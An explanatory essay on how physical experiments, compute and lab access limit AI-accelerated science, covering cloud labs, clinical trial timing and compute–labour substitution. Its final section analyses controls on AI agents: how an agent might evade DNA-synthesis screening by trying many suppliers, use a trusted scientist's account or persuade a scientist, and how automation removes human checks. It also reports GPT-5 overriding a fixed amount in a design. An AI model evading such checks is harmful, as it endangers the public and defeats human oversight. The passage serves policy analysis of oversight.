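In its laboratory notes, GPT-5 suggested more than 20 ingredients that weren't on its list. The staff bought those they could find, and several ended up in the best mixtures. GPT-5 was asking for a wider choice of experiments that could help it reach its goal. This is weak evidence that it valued the new ingredients, because asking didn't lower any score and GPT-5 used them sparingly at first.

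AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a longer chain of steps. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, describes how several AI agents divide the work of reading the literature, choosing chemicals, planning the procedure, writing code for the instruments and analysing the results. The system can coordinate more than 20 kinds of instrument. In its main demonstration, it used 11,382 machine operations to write digital data into DNA, store the DNA and read the data back without errors. People still restocked the chemicals and maintained the machines.

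Connecting the instruments can itself be a large job, since each manufacturer tends to use its own software. Anthropic released a shared standard for this on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*). The standard gives every device the same commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. It also gives the agent a file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, this cuts the work from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

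Anthropic also describes its model Claude aligning a laser. Claude moved the laser slightly, used a camera to see where the beam had gone, and repeated this until it understood the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a program that aligned the laser with a single command. Claude needed both the actuator and the sensor to learn the task, but afterwards the program could do it without further reasoning.

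Early users report mixed results. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent ran one kind of drug-dose experiment about three times faster than before. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for software bugs until researchers explained the cause. These reports come from Anthropic and its partners, and nobody has yet compared the standard with other ways of connecting the same equipment.

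A laboratory can also work quickly without being reliable. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. In 2023 the laboratory's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They corrected the paper after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

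### Delays that money can and can't remove

More money could remove some of these delays by paying for more robots, incubators and night-shift staff, but it can't make cells divide faster.

The Ginkgo project had both kinds of delay. Its mixtures usually spent 20 hours in an incubator, so six consecutive rounds needed at least five days, even with room for every mixture in a round at once. The project took six months, so the chemistry accounted for about 3% of it. The rest included preparing ingredients, running batches in turn and improving the process. Some mixtures stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the cloud laboratory was busy. With more machines and staff, the same six rounds could have gone much faster.

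Money can even shorten some experiments on people, by paying for more participants. Suppose 2% of a group of patients have a heart attack each year, and a trial needs to record 200 heart attacks to show whether a drug prevents them. The trial will take about five years with 2,000 patients, but about one year with 10,000. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech gave their Covid vaccine or a placebo to about 43,000 people, and took less than four months to record the 170 infections in their final analysis.

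A one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that appears after five years, however many patients take part. Directly testing whether a drug taken at 50 prevents dementia at 70 takes 20 years. Researchers sometimes have to wait for a natural event too, as astronomers did when they needed an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun's gravity bends starlight.

An agent can try to replace a slow measurement with a quick one that predicts it, such as measuring blood pressure instead of waiting to count strokes. This works only if the quick measurement is a good guide, and somebody has to do the slow study at least once to find out. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prolong their lives. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a large trial two of them increased deaths.

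Google DeepMind also points out that cells need time to grow and reactions to finish, and that automated laboratories suit only some fields. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that most of the experiments people can automate are in chemistry and experiments with animals are much harder.

### How far will this slow advanced AI?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that AI could let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years (Fortune, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026).

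Amodei's essay lists limits that can hold back even a very intelligent system, including the speed of cells and animals, missing data, and laws that protect people. He argued that intelligent systems would find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing better experiments. He also thought that much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, such as gene editing, that scientists could have made years earlier. He expected progress to be ten times faster rather than a hundred times faster, partly because some experiments have to follow others.

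By the formula, a project can become ten times faster only if at most a tenth of its time is spent on steps that AI can't shorten. A new drug often takes 10 to 15 years to develop, including six or seven years of clinical trials, so it couldn't reach patients ten times sooner unless the trials also became much shorter.

But Amodei's forecast is about what a whole field can achieve, and a field can run many projects at once. If companies put ten times as many good drugs into six-year trials, ten times as many will come out six years later, though no trial runs faster. They would need enough patients, doctors and money, but people can reduce these shortages. Parallel work helps much less when each discovery depends on the last. If every step needs the result of a six-year trial, researchers can complete only one step in a decade. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much future progress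 in biology will require long chains of slow experiments, which nobody knows.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower change. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the buildings and the work. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, and they expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is self-driving cars, whose developers had to gather experience on real roads without endangering people.

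Most of these limits come from people and organisations, so people can change them. A hospital committee that meets twice a year delays a trial just as an incubator does, but the committee could meet more often. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is strongest where good reasons for caution will remain after the technology improves.

Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 that many people, including doctors and lawyers, already use AI in sensitive work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. This is good evidence that adoption can be fast when a tool needs only a computer, but weaker evidence about how soon a laboratory can answer an untested question.

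Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* gives a different reason to expect fast progress. Science has always needed talented, highly trained people, who are hard to find. If AI agents can do research independently, companies can get more researchers by building more chips, and have them work on many questions in parallel. This argument is persuasive for mathematics, but in biology a million new researchers would soon be waiting for the same microscopes, unless they also found ways to need fewer of them or to build more.

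DeBardeleben considers a stronger objection to the idea that physical access limits progress: choosing experiments and checking results both involve reasoning, so capable agents should make these easier too. He accepts this but replies that a model can't use a measurement that nobody has made. He imagines agents that propose 10,000 materials for an extreme environment and use simulations to cut the list to 40. The programme then chooses six to make, and finds instrument time for only two. Better simulations might help it pick a better two, but they wouldn't show whether either one survives. DeBardeleben's employer owns many rare instruments and would become more important if he were right, though this doesn't affect the logic of the example.

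### When the laboratory is a computer

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, avoids most of these delays because its AI agents first speed up AI research inside a single company and reach the rest of the economy later.

An AI researcher's experiment usually trains a model in some new way and measures how well it performs. The code, data and random numbers together determine the result, so in principle an agent that has them needs no further information to work it out. AI research is therefore unusually limited by computation, and for it compute and laboratory access are largely the same resource. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went on experiments and other research rather than the final training of the models it released.

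This doesn't remove the fixed step, since a training run can take months. If AI agents multiply the number of researchers but the supply of chips stays the same, progress depends on whether research labour can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. In a common model,

output = [0.4 × compute^ρ + 0.6 × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are only for illustration. The table shows how much output would increase if labour grew and compute didn't, with both starting at 1.

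| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 15.8 | none |
| 2 | 5.3 | 41.0 | none |

With σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as for the 100-day project, so a company with unlimited researchers could not exceed 2.5 times its original speed. If σ is 1 or more, extra researchers can keep increasing output without extra chips.

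Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave an estimate well above 1, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. Their second model accounted for the increasing compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the most advanced AI systems. It gave an estimate close to zero, which suggests that the two are strong complements. Data from four companies over ten years are not enough to show which model is right, and they describe human researchers, whom AI agents may not resemble.

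Much of the disagreement is about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that compute would constrain progress less than the usual economic estimates suggest, because the same chips can run more experiments as AI researchers find more efficient methods, and clever researchers can learn more from each experiment. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, in which case the large experiment is still necessary.

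The evidence from 2026 doesn't give a clear estimate either. OpenAI says that by mid-August its researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agent time per human workday, and that its active experimenters were running a record number of experiments each. DeBardeleben notes that these figures are preliminary and that extra compute may explain part of the rise in experiments. A company could learn more by giving similar research teams the same compute but different numbers of agents, then comparing their progress.

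Even AI research needs the outside world for some things. A company can't calculate how people will use a new model, or whether the model can help a chemist with a real reaction. It also needs factories to make more chips and power stations to run them, and both take years to build.

### Who controls access to laboratories?

Universities, companies and governments own most of the equipment for experiments outside computing, and many scientists already struggle to get enough time on it. AI companies are acquiring their own laboratories. Google DeepMind has set up a wet lab inside the Francis Crick Institute in London and pays independent scientists to test ideas from its agents.

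Cloud laboratories make it easier to buy access to physical experiments. Ginkgo launched its Cloud Lab for customers in March 2026 with EstiMate, an AI agent that reads a plain-language description of an experiment and quotes a price. Other AI agents can write such descriptions as easily as scientists can, so the company's checks on its customers and their experiments become more important.

In the published work with GPT-5, software checked that each design used available ingredients in permitted amounts before the robots ran it. This kept out experiments that the robots couldn't carry out, and only two of 480 designs had serious flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed amount of one solution to make room for other ingredients, and the mixtures came out too large. The researchers then added a rule against this. The mistake was harmless, but it shows that such software catches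 only the problems its designers have thought of. The software also checked only whether an experiment was possible, so it could have approved a dangerous one.

In biology, the companies that make synthetic DNA do most of the screening for danger. Many compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but this screening has been largely voluntary and has had serious gaps. In a test that American researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

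A high detection rate at each supplier isn't enough if an agent can keep trying. Suppose 20 suppliers each independently catch a dangerous order 95% of the time. If the agent tries all of them, the chance that at least one misses the order is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the suppliers shared every refusal immediately and the agent had to try them one by one, it would succeed only if the first supplier missed the order, which has a 5% chance. Sharing refusals would help much more than raising each supplier's detection rate from 95% to 97%, which would still leave the agent a 46% chance of success.

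Anthropic's standard lets the user of a robot arm or a laser set safety limits for any agent that operates it. Anthropic has so far offered the standard only to laboratories and manufacturers that apply, but plans to release it openly. After that, equipment owners would have to decide which agents to allow and which limits to set.

DeBardeleben suggests that an institution could do this by specifying which actions an agent may only recommend, which need approval, and which it may take alone. It would also base each agent's access on its purpose and record of reliable behaviour, keep logs for later review, and name someone responsible for every action with serious consequences. He warns that agents can act much faster than people can review their actions, so reviewers may start to approve everything. He therefore wants controls outside the agent that can pause its work immediately and preserve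 enough information for a person to understand what happened.

These checks can restrain an agent only if it needs something they cover. They wouldn't stop an agent trying to prove theorems, write software or improve its own training methods. They might not stop an agent that used a trusted scientist's account or persuaded the scientist to run the experiment for it. They would also do little to stop a company that owned both the agent and the laboratory from running the experiment.

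Automation could also weaken an unplanned check that laboratories now have. A technician preparing chemicals may notice that an experiment looks dangerous and refuse to continue. A laboratory that runs all night without staff has nobody there to notice, and the A-Lab alerts a graduate student when a machine has stopped, not when an experiment looks suspicious.

If an agent's plan requires a slow experiment, people have more time to discover the plan and stop it. An agent that needed a two-year experiment would depend for those two years on equipment, deliveries and power that somebody else might control.
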